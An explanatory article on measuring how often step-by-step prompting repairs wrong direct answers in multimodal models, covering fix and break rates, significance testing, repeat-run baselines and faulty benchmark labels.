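# Does chain-of-thought prompting repair shallow answers in multimodal models? Fix rates and hidden capability

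## What is a shallow-answer failure?

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, and sometimes audio or video, as well as text. People use such models to answer questions about photographs, charts and diagrams. A question's difficulty does not always predict whether a model will get it wrong. For example, a model may describe a detail of a picture correctly and then get a yes/no question about the same detail wrong. Models get some of these questions right when they write out their reasoning before answering. Whether this shows that they had the ability from the start depends on what went wrong in the first answer.

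A shallow-answer failure is a wrong direct answer to a question that other evidence suggests the model could answer. A direct answer is one given at once, with no written reasoning before it. *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple case. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, was shown a picture of a man in a cap and asked whether the cap was beige. It wrongly answered yes, but gave the right colour when asked to describe the cap. The researchers built a benchmark, LazyBench, around cases like this and called the behaviour laziness. "Shallow-answer failure" is more neutral, because "laziness" suggests withheld effort, which a pair of mismatched answers cannot establish.

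### From pixels to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, each represented as a list of numbers (a vector). An image must also be converted into vectors. In the common design, which *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) sets out, a vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and then refines each vector using information from the others. A second component, the projector, converts the results into vectors of the size the language model uses. These visual tokens join the text tokens in one sequence, and both pass through the same layers. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) treats this arrangement as typical of current models.

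The compression can be heavy. Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). It then averages neighbouring patches down to 256 visual tokens, so each token represents a square 56 pixels wide. Commercial models divide images more finely. Anthropic counts one token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels, and its developer guide, *Vision*, lists 1,296 tokens for an image of 1,000 by 1,000. Many of OpenAI's models use patches of 32 by 32. If a detail is lost at this stage, the model can't recover it by writing more, unless it has a tool for cropping the image and processing it again.

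The language model then produces its reply one token at a time. If it answers only "yes", that token comes from a single pass through the layers, without any intermediate result written out. If it writes a description first, each word becomes part of the input for the next, so by the time it answers the yes/no question, its input includes a sentence about the colour of the cap. The visual tokens have not changed, but the model has used them in many more passes.

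Zhao and colleagues suspect that the failures occur because a short answer lets the model look at the image only briefly, while a description requires it to look repeatedly. They leave testing this hypothesis to later work, partly because they had no access to the internals of the commercial models.

### The two conditions

Experiments on this question put the same image and the same question to the same model twice and change only the instruction. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, write the two conditions as follows, with slightly simplified symbols:

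- Direct answer: a = M(I, d, q)
- Step-by-step prompting: r, a = M(I, c, q)

Here M is the model, I the image, q the question and a the final answer. The direct prompt d can be as plain as "Please generate the answer directly." The step-by-step prompt c is an instruction to "first think about the reasoning process as an internal monologue" and then answer. The extra output r is the chain of thought, the intermediate steps the model writes before its final answer.

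One example is a geometry question about a figure in which four angles, x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2, together make a straight line. Under the direct prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose 168 for x. Under the step-by-step prompt, it added the four fractions to get 15x/12, set the sum equal to 180 degrees and got the correct answer, 144.

Some chain-of-thought prompts also point the model to the part of the picture that matters, which "think step by step" does not do. For a LazyBench picture of a motorcycle racer, Zhao and colleagues asked the model to describe the outfit on the racer's upper body and then say whether the suit had long sleeves. They call this a chain-of-thought method, and it does make the model write before it answers.

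### What counts as evidence

A wrong direct answer followed by a right answer under step-by-step prompting is not enough to show a shallow-answer failure. In the geometry example, the model may have worked out 144 by writing out the steps, without already being able to produce it directly. If a corrected answer counted as proof that the model already had that ability, every corrected answer would be a shallow-answer failure by definition. We could then never use the fix rate, roughly the share of wrong direct answers that become right under step-by-step prompting, to test whether the failures were shallow.

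So the evidence has to come from elsewhere. If the model correctly describes the relevant detail, that shows the information gets from the image into the language model in a usable form. If it correctly answers the same question when the content of the picture is given as text, that shows it has the necessary knowledge and can do the reasoning. For the cap, a correct description is nearly enough, because the question asks only about colour. The geometry problem calls for both, because describing the figure wouldn't test the algebra and a text version wouldn't test whether the model can read the figure.

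Even together, both only suggest that the model had what it needed to answer correctly. The model produces a description over many forward passes, so the description cannot show that the same information was available when the model gave a one-word answer.

Three other kinds of failure can look the same from outside.

Jin and colleagues reproduce an example of misperception. Shown a scene with nine objects, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reasoned step by step, listed seven and answered seven. The list was two objects short, just like the answer, so nothing here suggests that the model had detected the other two. OpenAI and Anthropic warn developers that object counts may be approximate.

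Some failures come from missing knowledge. Zhao and colleagues discuss an altered NBA logo in which the figure is a singer. Models could describe every element of the image and still not know who the figure was. A person who had never heard of the singer would fail the same way.

One example of faulty reasoning involves a puzzle that Jin and colleagues include, in which a hexagon holds the numbers 6, 4, 7, 1 and 9 and one blank. The missing number is 3, because the numbers pair off into tens (6 with 4, 1 with 9 and 7 with 3). GPT-4o gave 3 when it answered directly. When it reasoned step by step, it listed the five numbers, tried several patterns that did not fit, settled briefly on 6 and finally answered 8.

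In principle, the two independent tests separate these cases:

| Failure | Describes the detail correctly? | Answers correctly when the picture's content comes as text? |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow answer | Yes | Yes |
| Misperception | No | Yes |
| Missing knowledge | Yes | Only if the text also supplies the missing fact |
| Faulty reasoning | Yes | No, even with every fact supplied |

Real errors are harder to classify than this suggests. When Jin and colleagues sorted failed chains of thought by hand, they also needed categories for misunderstood questions and for answers in the wrong format. Sometimes the test is at fault, as Zhao and colleagues showed when they found benchmark questions that were too vague to answer or could not be answered from the image alone.

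### Where step-by-step prompting came from

The technique began with text. Nye and colleagues had already improved models' performance, mainly on programs, by using intermediate computations they called scratchpads, according to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) then showed that a prompt alone could produce much of the benefit. The prompt placed a handful of worked solutions, usually eight, before the question, and the model imitated their format. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the prompt contained ordinary examples, but when it contained worked examples, the model wrote out the subtraction and addition and reached 9.

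Their gains had limits that matter for images. The method helped only models of around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than without it. It helped most on problems with many steps, and on the easiest set, where one operation is enough, the change was negative or very small. Naming the colour of a cap also takes only one step, so the arithmetic results give little reason to expect that writing more would help. If a model does correct its answer about the cap, the explanation is probably different from the one for algebra.

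Later that year Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the worked examples and added "Let's think step by step" after the question. They then gave the model its own reasoning in a second prompt to get the final answer. With one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, which consists of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on the harder GSM8K. Accuracy on commonsense questions did not really improve. The paper is also an early source for the idea that such gains reveal something the model already had, which it describes as "enormous zero-shot knowledge hidden inside LLMs".

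The same experiments show that a prompt's wording can exaggerate the benefit of reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts, the model scored 12.7% without reasoning and 54.8% with it. Kojima and colleagues then repeated the test with a plainer phrase, "The answer is", to draw out the final answer. This time the model scored 54.3% without reasoning and 52.3% with it. The 42-point gain became a 2-point loss because the first direct prompt had greatly understated the model's ability.

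*Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early work on images. Its method, usually called Multimodal-CoT, involves training two small models, each with under a billion parameters, although the name suggests a prompting method. The first model takes the question and the image and writes a rationale. The second takes the question, the image and that rationale, and gives the answer.

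Zhang and colleagues chose this design because a simpler approach had failed. On ScienceQA, a benchmark of science questions, a text-only model trained to answer directly scored 81.63%. When they trained it to write a rationale first, accuracy fell to 69.32%. Splitting the work into two stages brought it to 78.57%, still below the direct answer, and adding image features raised it to 85.31%. In one example, about whether two magnets attract, the model without image features wrongly stated that two south poles faced each other and based its answer on that. They found invented statements like this in 56% of the 50 errors they sampled, and image features corrected 60.7% of those mistakes. The 60.7% measures the effect of giving a model visual information it lacked, so it can't serve as a fix rate for prompts meant to draw out an ability the model already has.

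### From prompts to settings

Many current models are reasoning models, which developers have trained to write long chains of thought without being asked. Users of these models now choose between the two conditions largely through a setting rather than the prompt, and on several leading models the direct condition is no longer available. According to Anthropic's guide *Thinking*, reasoning is on by default in Claude 5 and later models, and users cannot turn it off on Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5. Google Cloud says users cannot turn it off on Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro either. OpenAI's reasoning effort settings can range from "none" to "max", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra do not accept "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI recommends for visual reasoning, still accepts it.

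A test of low against high effort compares two amounts of reasoning, so some shallow-answer failures may already have disappeared in the low condition. In the high condition, Claude's adaptive mode can skip the reasoning on a simple request, and a yes/no question about a cap may well count as simple. Telling a reasoning model to answer directly may shorten the visible reply without removing the hidden reasoning. Outside researchers can't easily check this, because Anthropic returns at most a summary of the chain of thought and OpenAI does not show its models' reasoning tokens. Clean comparisons need models that can still answer without reasoning, such as the 14 non-reasoning models that Jin and colleagues tested under both prompts.

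## How is a fix rate calculated?

A fix rate measures how a model's results on individual questions change between two prompts, so researchers can't calculate it from the two accuracy scores alone. They give the model every question under both prompts, mark each answer right or wrong, and sort the questions into four groups based on the two results.

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a test of this kind. Its 440 questions ask where one object in a photograph is in relation to another, for example to the left or above. A question counted as right only if the model answered it correctly in two different orderings, which puts chance at 25%. For Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

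| | Right step by step | Wrong step by step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right directly | 216 | 48 (broken) | 264 |
| Wrong directly | 115 (fixed) | 61 | 176 |
| Total | 331 | 109 | 440 |

The fix rate is the number of fixed answers divided by the number of wrong direct answers, 115/176 or 65.3%. The break rate is the number of broken answers divided by the number of right direct answers, 48/264 or 18.2%. Because the denominators differ, subtracting one rate from the other does not give the change in accuracy. The rates are 47 percentage points apart, but accuracy rose by 15 points, from 60.0% to 75.2%.

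### From the two rates to accuracy

Let a be the model's accuracy under the direct prompt (in the previous section it stood for a single answer) and c its accuracy under the step-by-step prompt. F is the fix rate and B the break rate. The right answers under step-by-step prompting are the ones the model kept plus the ones it fixed:

c = a(1 − B) + (1 − a)F

Subtracting a from both sides gives the change in accuracy:

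c − a = (1 − a)F − aB

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and step-by-step prompting has a fix rate (F) of 40% and a break rate (B) of 10%. If the model's direct accuracy (a) is 60%, prompting fixes 160 of its 400 wrong answers and breaks 60 of its 600 right ones, so accuracy rises to 70%. If direct accuracy is 90%, the same rates produce 40 fixes and 90 breaks, and accuracy falls to 85%. Fixes and breaks cancel when a = F/(F + B), which is 80% here. Above that level, step-by-step prompting breaks more answers than it fixes, even though the fix rate is four times the break rate.

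*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2024) derives the same equation for self-correction, in which a model reconsiders an answer it has already given. On the GSM8K word problems, Llama3-8B-Instruct fixed 44.9% of its wrong answers and broke 8.3% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo broke only 3.2% of its right answers, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, partly because it had so few wrong answers to fix. With Llama's fix and break rates, it would have lost about five points.

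Some experiments re-run only the questions that a model got wrong. That is enough to calculate a fix rate, but it misses any right answers that the new prompt breaks. In the spatial test, Gemma-3-4b answered 232 of the 440 questions correctly under the direct prompt. Step-by-step prompting fixed 74 of its 208 failures but broke 102 of its right answers, so accuracy fell from 52.7% to 46.4%. Re-running only the 208 failures, and assuming that the other answers stayed right, would have shown a rise to 69.5%. In *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (2024), the number of right answers that turn wrong is zero by design, so no losses offset its gains.

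### When a paper gives only two accuracies

Most papers report a and c but not the four counts. Those two numbers still limit what the fix rate can be. Let f be the share of all questions that the model fixed and b the share that it broke, so that f − b = c − a. Since b cannot be negative, f is at least c − a. It also cannot exceed 1 − a, the share of questions that were wrong to begin with, or c, the share that were right in the end. Dividing by 1 − a turns these limits into limits on the fix rate:

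max(0, c − a)/(1 − a) ≤ F ≤ min(1, c/(1 − a))

The same reasoning puts the break rate between max(0, a − c)/a and min(1, (1 − c)/a).

| Case | a | c | Possible fix rate | Actual fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 60% | 70% | 25% to 100% | 40% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, spatial questions | 60.0% | 75.2% | 38% to 100% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-3-4b, spatial questions | 52.7% | 46.4% | 0% to 98% | 35.6% |
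| GPT-3 model, MultiArith | 17.7% | 78.7% | 74% to 96% | Not reported |

Gemma's two accuracies are consistent with almost any fix rate. The range of possible fix rates is narrow only for the MultiArith result of Kojima and colleagues, because the direct score was very low and the gain very large. The lower limit is the fix rate if the model changed no correct answers to wrong ones. When accuracy rises, this limit equals the percentage reduction in errors, so a paper that reports that reduction has given the smallest fix rate consistent with its results.

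A narrow range for the fix rate can still mislead. On StrategyQA, Kojima and colleagues' first pair of scores puts the fix rate between 48% and 63%, but their pair with the plainer answer phrase is consistent with any value from 0% to 100%. The first range was narrow only because the model failed so often with the direct prompt.

If a paper gives a fix rate as well as both accuracies, the break rate follows from the equation. LazyBench gives all three, but its fix rates don't match the denominator it describes. Zhao and colleagues describe the fix rate as the proportion of laziness cases fixed, meaning failures in which the model had described the relevant detail correctly. On the yes/no questions, GPT-4V had 72 failures, 51 of them laziness cases, and a reported fix rate of 41.67%. Fixing 30 of 72 failures gives that rate, but no whole number out of 51 does. The other four models' figures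 also fit only if the denominator is all failures.

On that reading, GPT-4V fixed 30 answers and broke 6 of the 29 it had right, a break rate of 21%. GPT-4o fixed 15 of 40 and broke 4 of 61, or 7%. The paper also wrongly lists GPT-4o as having the largest yes/no gain, 24.76 points. The model's two accuracies, 60.40% and 71.29%, are only 10.89 points apart, which is the smallest gain of the five models.

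### Testing the difference

The usual test for paired results like these is McNemar's test, introduced in 1947. It uses only the questions that the model answered correctly in one condition and incorrectly in the other, because the rest carry no information about a difference, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains. If step-by-step prompting made no difference to overall accuracy, a changed result would be as likely to be a fix as a break. The test calculates how often fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the fixes and breaks did.

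*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a small example with 20 items, 8 fixes and 1 break. Accuracy rises by 7/20, or 35 percentage points, but the significance test uses only the 9 items that changed. The probability that nine fair coin tosses split 8 to 1 or more unevenly, in either direction, is 2 × (1 + 9)/512, or about 0.04.

For larger samples, researchers often use an approximation:

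χ² = (|fixes − breaks| − 1)² / (fixes + breaks)

A value above 3.84 corresponds to a probability below 5%. Qwen2-VL-2B's 115 fixes and 48 breaks give 26.7, so chance alone would very rarely produce a gain this large. Gemma's 74 fixes and 102 breaks give 4.1, just above the threshold. Borderline results can depend on the version of the test. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares two language models on 10,042 questions and reports a probability of 0.049 from the approximation without the "− 1" and 0.054 from the exact calculation.

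The same pair of accuracies can pass or fail a significance test, depending on how many items the classifiers disagree on. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes two classifiers that score 99.7% and 99.6% on 10,000 items. If only the better one is correct on 11 items and only the other is correct on 1, χ² is 6.8. If those counts are 25 and 15, the gap is still ten items, but χ² is 2.0.

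Breaks also affect how many questions an experiment needs. With the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, Kotawala's formula requires about 7.85 × (d − g²)/g² questions, where g is the gain in accuracy and d is the share of questions whose result changes. In the worked example, accuracy rises 10 points and results change on 22% of questions, so the experiment needs about 165 questions. With the same gain and no breaks, 71 would be enough. If the model fixed every wrong answer and broke half of its right ones, the gain would still be 10 points, but detecting it would take about 540 questions.

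McNemar's test only compares the number of fixes with the number of breaks. A model with 100 of each would show no effect, although 200 answers had changed. The test cannot show whether the reasoning caused the fixes, since a repeat run or a lucky guess also repairs some answers. It also means little when an experiment re-runs only failures, because no breaks can occur and six fixes are enough for a "significant" result, however many failures there were.

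### Comparing models

The fix rate is 65.3% for Qwen2-VL-2B and 35.6% for Gemma-3-4b. The formula shows that Qwen gained more accuracy from reasoning, but the two rates are calculated on different sets of questions. Qwen failed 176 of the 440 questions and Gemma failed 208. Those failures total less than 440, so the two sets could have no questions in common.

A fix rate is calculated over the questions a model initially failed, and a stronger model's failures tend to be harder questions. Suppose step-by-step prompting fixes 80% of failures on 100 easier questions and 10% on 100 harder ones. A weak model that fails all 200 has a fix rate of 45%, while a strong model that fails only the harder 100 has a fix rate of 10%, even though both models have the same fix rate on the questions they both failed.

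A similar effect may explain a result in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026). Three text models each attempted 500 math word problems and then tried to correct their own errors. DeepSeek-Chat, which was 94% accurate, corrected 5 of its 30 errors. GPT-3.5-Turbo, at 66%, corrected 45 of 168, and Claude-3-Haiku, at 70%, corrected 43 of 148. Li suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors, since 62% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's.

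The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The models classified their own errors, and with only 30 failures, DeepSeek's 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 35%, which includes both other models' rates.

Yang and colleagues try to make models comparable by adjusting for their starting accuracy. Their score is (c − a²)/(2a − 2a²), where a is the starting accuracy and c is the accuracy afterwards. A score of 0.5 means no change. The score is 0.67 for Llama3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K and 0.37 for GPT-4 Turbo. It adjusts for how many failures each model had, but not for how hard those failures were.

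A more direct remedy is to compare models only on questions that all of them failed, or to give them all the same errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) does something similar within each model by presenting the same error either as the model's own or as someone else's. The 14 open models tested reliably corrected errors presented as someone else's but often missed the same errors when presented as their own. Because the errors are identical, differences in difficulty cannot explain the gap.

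### Measures with similar names

The recovery rate of Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, is easy to mistake for a fix rate. It concerns errors within a single chain of thought. A judge model, GPT-4o, reads the question, the correct answer and everything the tested model wrote. For multimodal models it then looks for seven kinds of failure, such as an invalid inference, an invented visual detail or neglect of the image. The definition is:

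Recovery rate = P(final answer is right, given at least one failure in the chain of thought)

This design has no direct condition, so if a model makes a mistake but still reaches the correct answer, that counts as a recovery even if the model would have answered correctly at once. A fix rate would not count that case.

The multimodal part of the study compared four reasoning models with three non-reasoning models, which mostly wrote out some reasoning too:

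| Benchmark | Recovery rate, reasoning models | Recovery rate, non-reasoning models | Accuracy, reasoning models | Accuracy, non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles | 23.0% | 8.4% | 36.5% | 29.7% |
| MathVista | 45.9% | 47.5% | 77.5% | 66.6% |
| MMMU | 32.9% | 33.8% | 59.2% | 52.4% |

On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics questions, the reasoning models had a slightly lower recovery rate but were 11 points more accurate, because they had fewer mistakes to recover from. GPT-4o found invalid inferences in 31.9% of their answers, compared with 55.3% for the non-reasoning models.

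One of the seven failures is the "lucky guess", which Nyandwi and colleagues define as a correct answer with wrong reasoning, so every lucky guess counts as a recovery. On MathVista, lucky guesses made up 27.0% of the non-reasoning models' answers. Answers without any detected failure were 96% to 99% accurate, which implies that recoveries made up about 29% of their answers. So roughly nine in ten of these models' recoveries were lucky guesses, and few can have involved a model correcting a mistake.

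*When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (Qi and Wang, 2026) uses "repair accuracy" to mean the share of held-out failures that a model answers correctly after further training. This measure compares two versions of a model rather than two prompts.

Self-correction research uses the closest method, counting wrong-to-right and right-to-wrong changes much as *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) counts rescues and losses on spatial questions. But in self-correction the model gives its second answer after seeing its first, while under step-by-step prompting it starts afresh. Self-correction results therefore depend partly on how readily the model changes its answer, and the prompt's wording affects that a great deal. When Yang and colleagues averaged Llama3-8B-Instruct's results over three benchmarks, a prompt that encouraged confidence gave a fix rate of 14.6% and a break rate of 3.8%, while one that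 encouraged criticism gave 48.7% and 32.2%.

Many of these studies also divide by all questions, which makes both rates look smaller. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, define their two rates this way, as do Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. Dividing the first rate by 1 − a and the second by a makes them comparable with F and B:

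| Model and test | Accuracy before and after | Wrong to right, of all questions | Right to wrong, of all questions | F | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH | 52.6%, 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| The same model after self-correction training | 60.0%, 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0%, 34.5% | 12.75% | 13.25% | 19.6% | 37.9% |
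| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0%, 13.5% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 12.4% | 77.3% |

The break rate in the last row shows that more than three-quarters of the model's right answers became wrong, though the row otherwise looks like a modest improvement. On BBEH, a set of hard reasoning problems, accuracy moved by half a point while 26% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

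Kumar and colleagues use both denominators in a single sentence. They write that training raised the rate of fixing wrong answers to 14.5%, a share of the wrong answers, and cut the proportion of right answers changed from 15.8% to 1.4%, both shares of all questions. As a share of the right answers, the proportion changed fell from 30.0% to 2.3%. The 14.5% also does not measure the effect of reasoning, because on MATH they asked the model to think step by step in its first attempt as well.

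## How many failures would be fixed without any reasoning?

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. A question that a model gets right nine times out of ten will sometimes appear among its failures, and the next attempt will probably succeed whether or not the prompt asks for reasoning. Because a fix rate counts wrong answers that become right by chance but leaves out right answers that become wrong, it can be well above zero even when neither the model nor the prompt has changed.

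Such misses can occur even on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) ran 18 models repeatedly on questions written to make models fail. All four human raters solved 86 of the questions, and at least one model failed at least once on 60 of those.

### The repeat-run baseline

Let p be the chance that a model answers a particular question correctly under the direct prompt. If the second run starts afresh, the chance of a wrong answer followed by a right one is (1 − p)p. Averaging this over all the questions, which is what E[ ] stands for, and dividing by the average chance of a wrong first answer gives the fix rate that repetition alone produces:

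Baseline fix rate = E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

Suppose p is 0.9 on 500 questions and 0.3 on another 500. On average, two runs of the same prompt give these counts:

| p | Wrong, then right | All wrong in run 1 | Right, then wrong | All right in run 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45 | 50 | 45 | 450 |
| 0.3 | 105 | 350 | 105 | 150 |
| Total | 150 | 400 | 150 | 600 |

The fix rate is 150/400, or 37.5%, and the break rate is 150/600, or 25%. Accuracy is 60% both times.

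In the previous section's worked example, accuracy also started at 60%, and step-by-step prompting had a fix rate of 40% and a break rate of 10%. If its questions were like these, prompting fixed only 10 more answers than a repeat run would have (160 against 150), but it broke 90 fewer (60 against 150). Nine-tenths of the accuracy gain would then have come from breaking fewer right answers, which the fix rate does not measure.

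The baseline depends on both accuracy and how much p varies between questions. Rearranging the formula gives a − Var(p)/(1 − a), where a is the direct accuracy and Var(p) is the variance of p. The baseline can therefore be anything from zero to a. At 60% accuracy, for example, it is 60% if p is 0.6 on every question, and zero if the model always gets the same 60% of questions right and the rest wrong.

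The upper limit is still useful when a study has no repeat runs. Qwen2-VL-2B's fix rate on the spatial questions, 65.3%, is slightly above its direct accuracy of 60.0%, so some of the fixes probably had a cause other than repetition. Gemma-3-4b's fix rate, 35.6%, is below its direct accuracy of 52.7%, so repetition could account for all of its fixes, depending on how much its answers vary from run to run.

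Even small variations between runs matter when failures are few. In *Escalate on Failure* (2026), two identical runs of a coding system had different results on 9 of 225 exercises, with 4 solved only in one run and 5 only in the other. If such a system failed 30 exercises in its first run and solved 5 of them by chance in a second, its fix rate would be 17%. The same project had early evidence that one model was better at programming in Rust and another in Python, but repeat runs did not confirm it.

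Extra attempts raise the baseline quickly. In the 1,000-question example, retrying from scratch until the first right answer would fix 57% of the failures with up to two retries and 70% with up to three.

Researchers can turn off the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always chooses the likeliest token. Repeat runs then change few answers or none. But when two answers are almost equally likely, a change in the prompt's wording can still switch the model from one to the other, and a step-by-step prompt always changes the wording.

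### Guesses and reversals

On multiple-choice questions, a model can fix some failures by guessing again. If it knows some of the answers and picks at random among k options for the rest, every failure is a wrong guess, and a new guess will be right 1/k of the time. The baseline fix rate is therefore 25% with four options and 50% with two, however many answers the model knows. On LazyBench's yes/no questions, GPT-4V fixed 41.67% of its failures, less than the 50% expected from random guessing, although its break rate of 21% suggests that it was not simply guessing.

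Random guessing fixes more failures if the model avoids its previous answer. After a failure on a question with k options, a random choice among the others is right 1/(k − 1) of the time, or 33% with four options. A yes/no question has only one other option, so a model that always reverses its answer has a fix rate of 100%. It also gets wrong every question it had right, so its accuracy goes from a to 1 − a, for example from 60% to 40%.

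A shift towards one answer can also fix failures without any reasoning. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, half with the correct answer yes and half with the correct answer no, and wrongly says yes to 150 and no to 50. If a new prompt makes it say no to everything, it fixes 75% of its failures without using the images, but its accuracy drops from 80% to 50%.

Subtracting the break rate from the fix rate corrects for only some of the fixes that happen without reasoning. If a model reverses a random third of its yes/no answers, both rates are 33% and the difference is zero. But in the repeat-run example, the difference is 12.5 points even though nothing changed between runs.

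### When the label is wrong

Some recorded failures are right answers that the benchmark marks as wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 yes/no questions have the wrong label, and a model gives the true answer 90% of the time. It gets 90 of the 900 correctly labelled questions wrong. It also gives 90 true answers to the mislabelled questions, and these all count as failures. Half of its 180 recorded failures are right answers, which it can "fix" only by making a new error. On the other 10 mislabelled questions, the model's wrong answers count as right, so correcting them would count as breaks.

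Qi and Wang measured how common this is. They repair a model through further training rather than prompting, but like some prompting studies, they begin by collecting its failures. They generated 2.5 million pairs of yes/no questions from existing annotations of photographs. The questions in each pair differ in one detail, such as whether a car is above or below a skateboard, and have opposite answers. A model passes a pair only if both its answers match the labels. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct failed 22.2% of the pairs.

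One of the two authors then checked 100 failed pairs against the photographs. Only 45 were clear model errors, while 37 had a wrong label and 18 were ambiguous. Even a model that answered every question truthfully could pass at most 63 of these pairs. Among pairs collected whether or not the model failed, the author disagreed with the labels on 16.6% of those where both questions had a clear yes-or-no answer. Selecting failures had roughly doubled the share of doubtful labels.

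The way difficult benchmarks are built can cause the same problem. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) rejected any question that leading models could already answer. This removes easy questions, but it also favours questions on which the models are right and the answer key is wrong, unless reviewers catch them. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the physics questions and found 16 with an incorrect or unphysical reference answer. After Zhai, Wang and colleagues corrected faulty questions and answers in *HLE-Verified* (2026), the accuracy of eight unchanged models on those items rose by 30 to 40 points on average, without longer reasoning.

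### What a high repair rate can hide

To remove bad labels, Qi and Wang had three other models answer each question without seeing its label, and kept a pair only if the majority agreed with both labels. Of the failures checked, 33.1% passed, compared with 72.5% of pairs drawn regardless of failure. Qi and Wang trained Qwen on 12,000 of the verified failures and held out 1,500 others, with different photographs, for testing.

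Before any training, the model already passed 10.0% of these 1,500 pairs, although it had failed every one of them earlier. The researchers compared the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" directly, so random sampling does not explain the change. The instruction around the question had changed from asking for a one-word answer to asking for a yes or no based only on what is visible in the image. Qi and Wang consider this the most likely cause, though they did not run an experiment to isolate it. For most of the answers that changed, the two probabilities had been fairly close. At the median, the wrong answer had been about 1.6 times as probable as the right one.

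When the questions were also reworded, the untrained model passed 25.1%. Counting pairs contributed a lot to that figure, partly because the new versions asked about different numbers. For the other four question types, the figure works out at about 17%.

Training raised the pass rate on held-out failures to 82.8%, but simple classifiers that saw only the text of the questions got 73.2% of the same pairs right. Many answers could be guessed from the wording. In the counting pairs, for instance, only questions about a single object used the singular, so answering yes to singular questions and no to plural ones solved 78.7% of those pairs. When Qi and Wang replaced each photograph with a black image, the trained model still passed 47.5% of the pairs, up from 1.9% before training.

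The measure fails most clearly on negated questions, such as whether there is *no* toaster to the left of a knife. The trained model repaired 88.9% of its held-out negation failures, but its accuracy on negation fell from 88.7% to 79.7% on pairs that the researchers had not selected for failure. Nearly all the negation failures, in both training and the test, concerned objects that were in the picture. The model learned to handle those but got worse at negated questions about absent objects, where its accuracy fell from 88.0% to 65.9%. The original model rarely failed such questions, so a test made of its failures contained very few of them.

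Across all five types of unselected pair, the training raised accuracy from 87.4% to 92.4%. It fixed 73.8% of the model's errors and made 4.9% of its right answers wrong. The repair rate on held-out failures could not have shown this improvement. A second version, trained on failures with unchecked labels, repaired 76.0% of the held-out failures, but its accuracy on unselected pairs fell to 80.8%. A third, trained on verified pairs chosen regardless of failure, repaired only 73.4% of the held-out failures but reached 92.0% accuracy on unselected pairs.

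The text-only result does not carry over directly to step-by-step prompting, because prompting does not let a model learn cues from thousands of other failures. The wrong labels and the sensitivity to wording do carry over, because they were present before the training began.

### Asking again in the same conversation

The repeat-run formula does not apply to self-correction, where the model's first answer is in its context. If researchers ask the model to reconsider only after wrong answers, the request also signals that the first answer was wrong, which reveals the correct answer to a yes/no question.

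*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some early studies of self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so a model reconsidered only when it was wrong. Under that rule, with up to two retries, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options per question, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Since correct answers were never reconsidered, the fix rate was 13.9/24.2, or 57%. Guessing at random among the options not yet rejected would fix half of the failures in two tries. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 82.0% to 85.5%, a fix rate of only 19%.

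Huang and colleagues then had the models reconsider every answer. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell to 38.1% after one round, so it had changed at least half of its right answers to wrong ones. The prompt included the instruction "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. More neutral wording did not solve this. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 37.5% when it was told to assume that its answer could be correct or incorrect.

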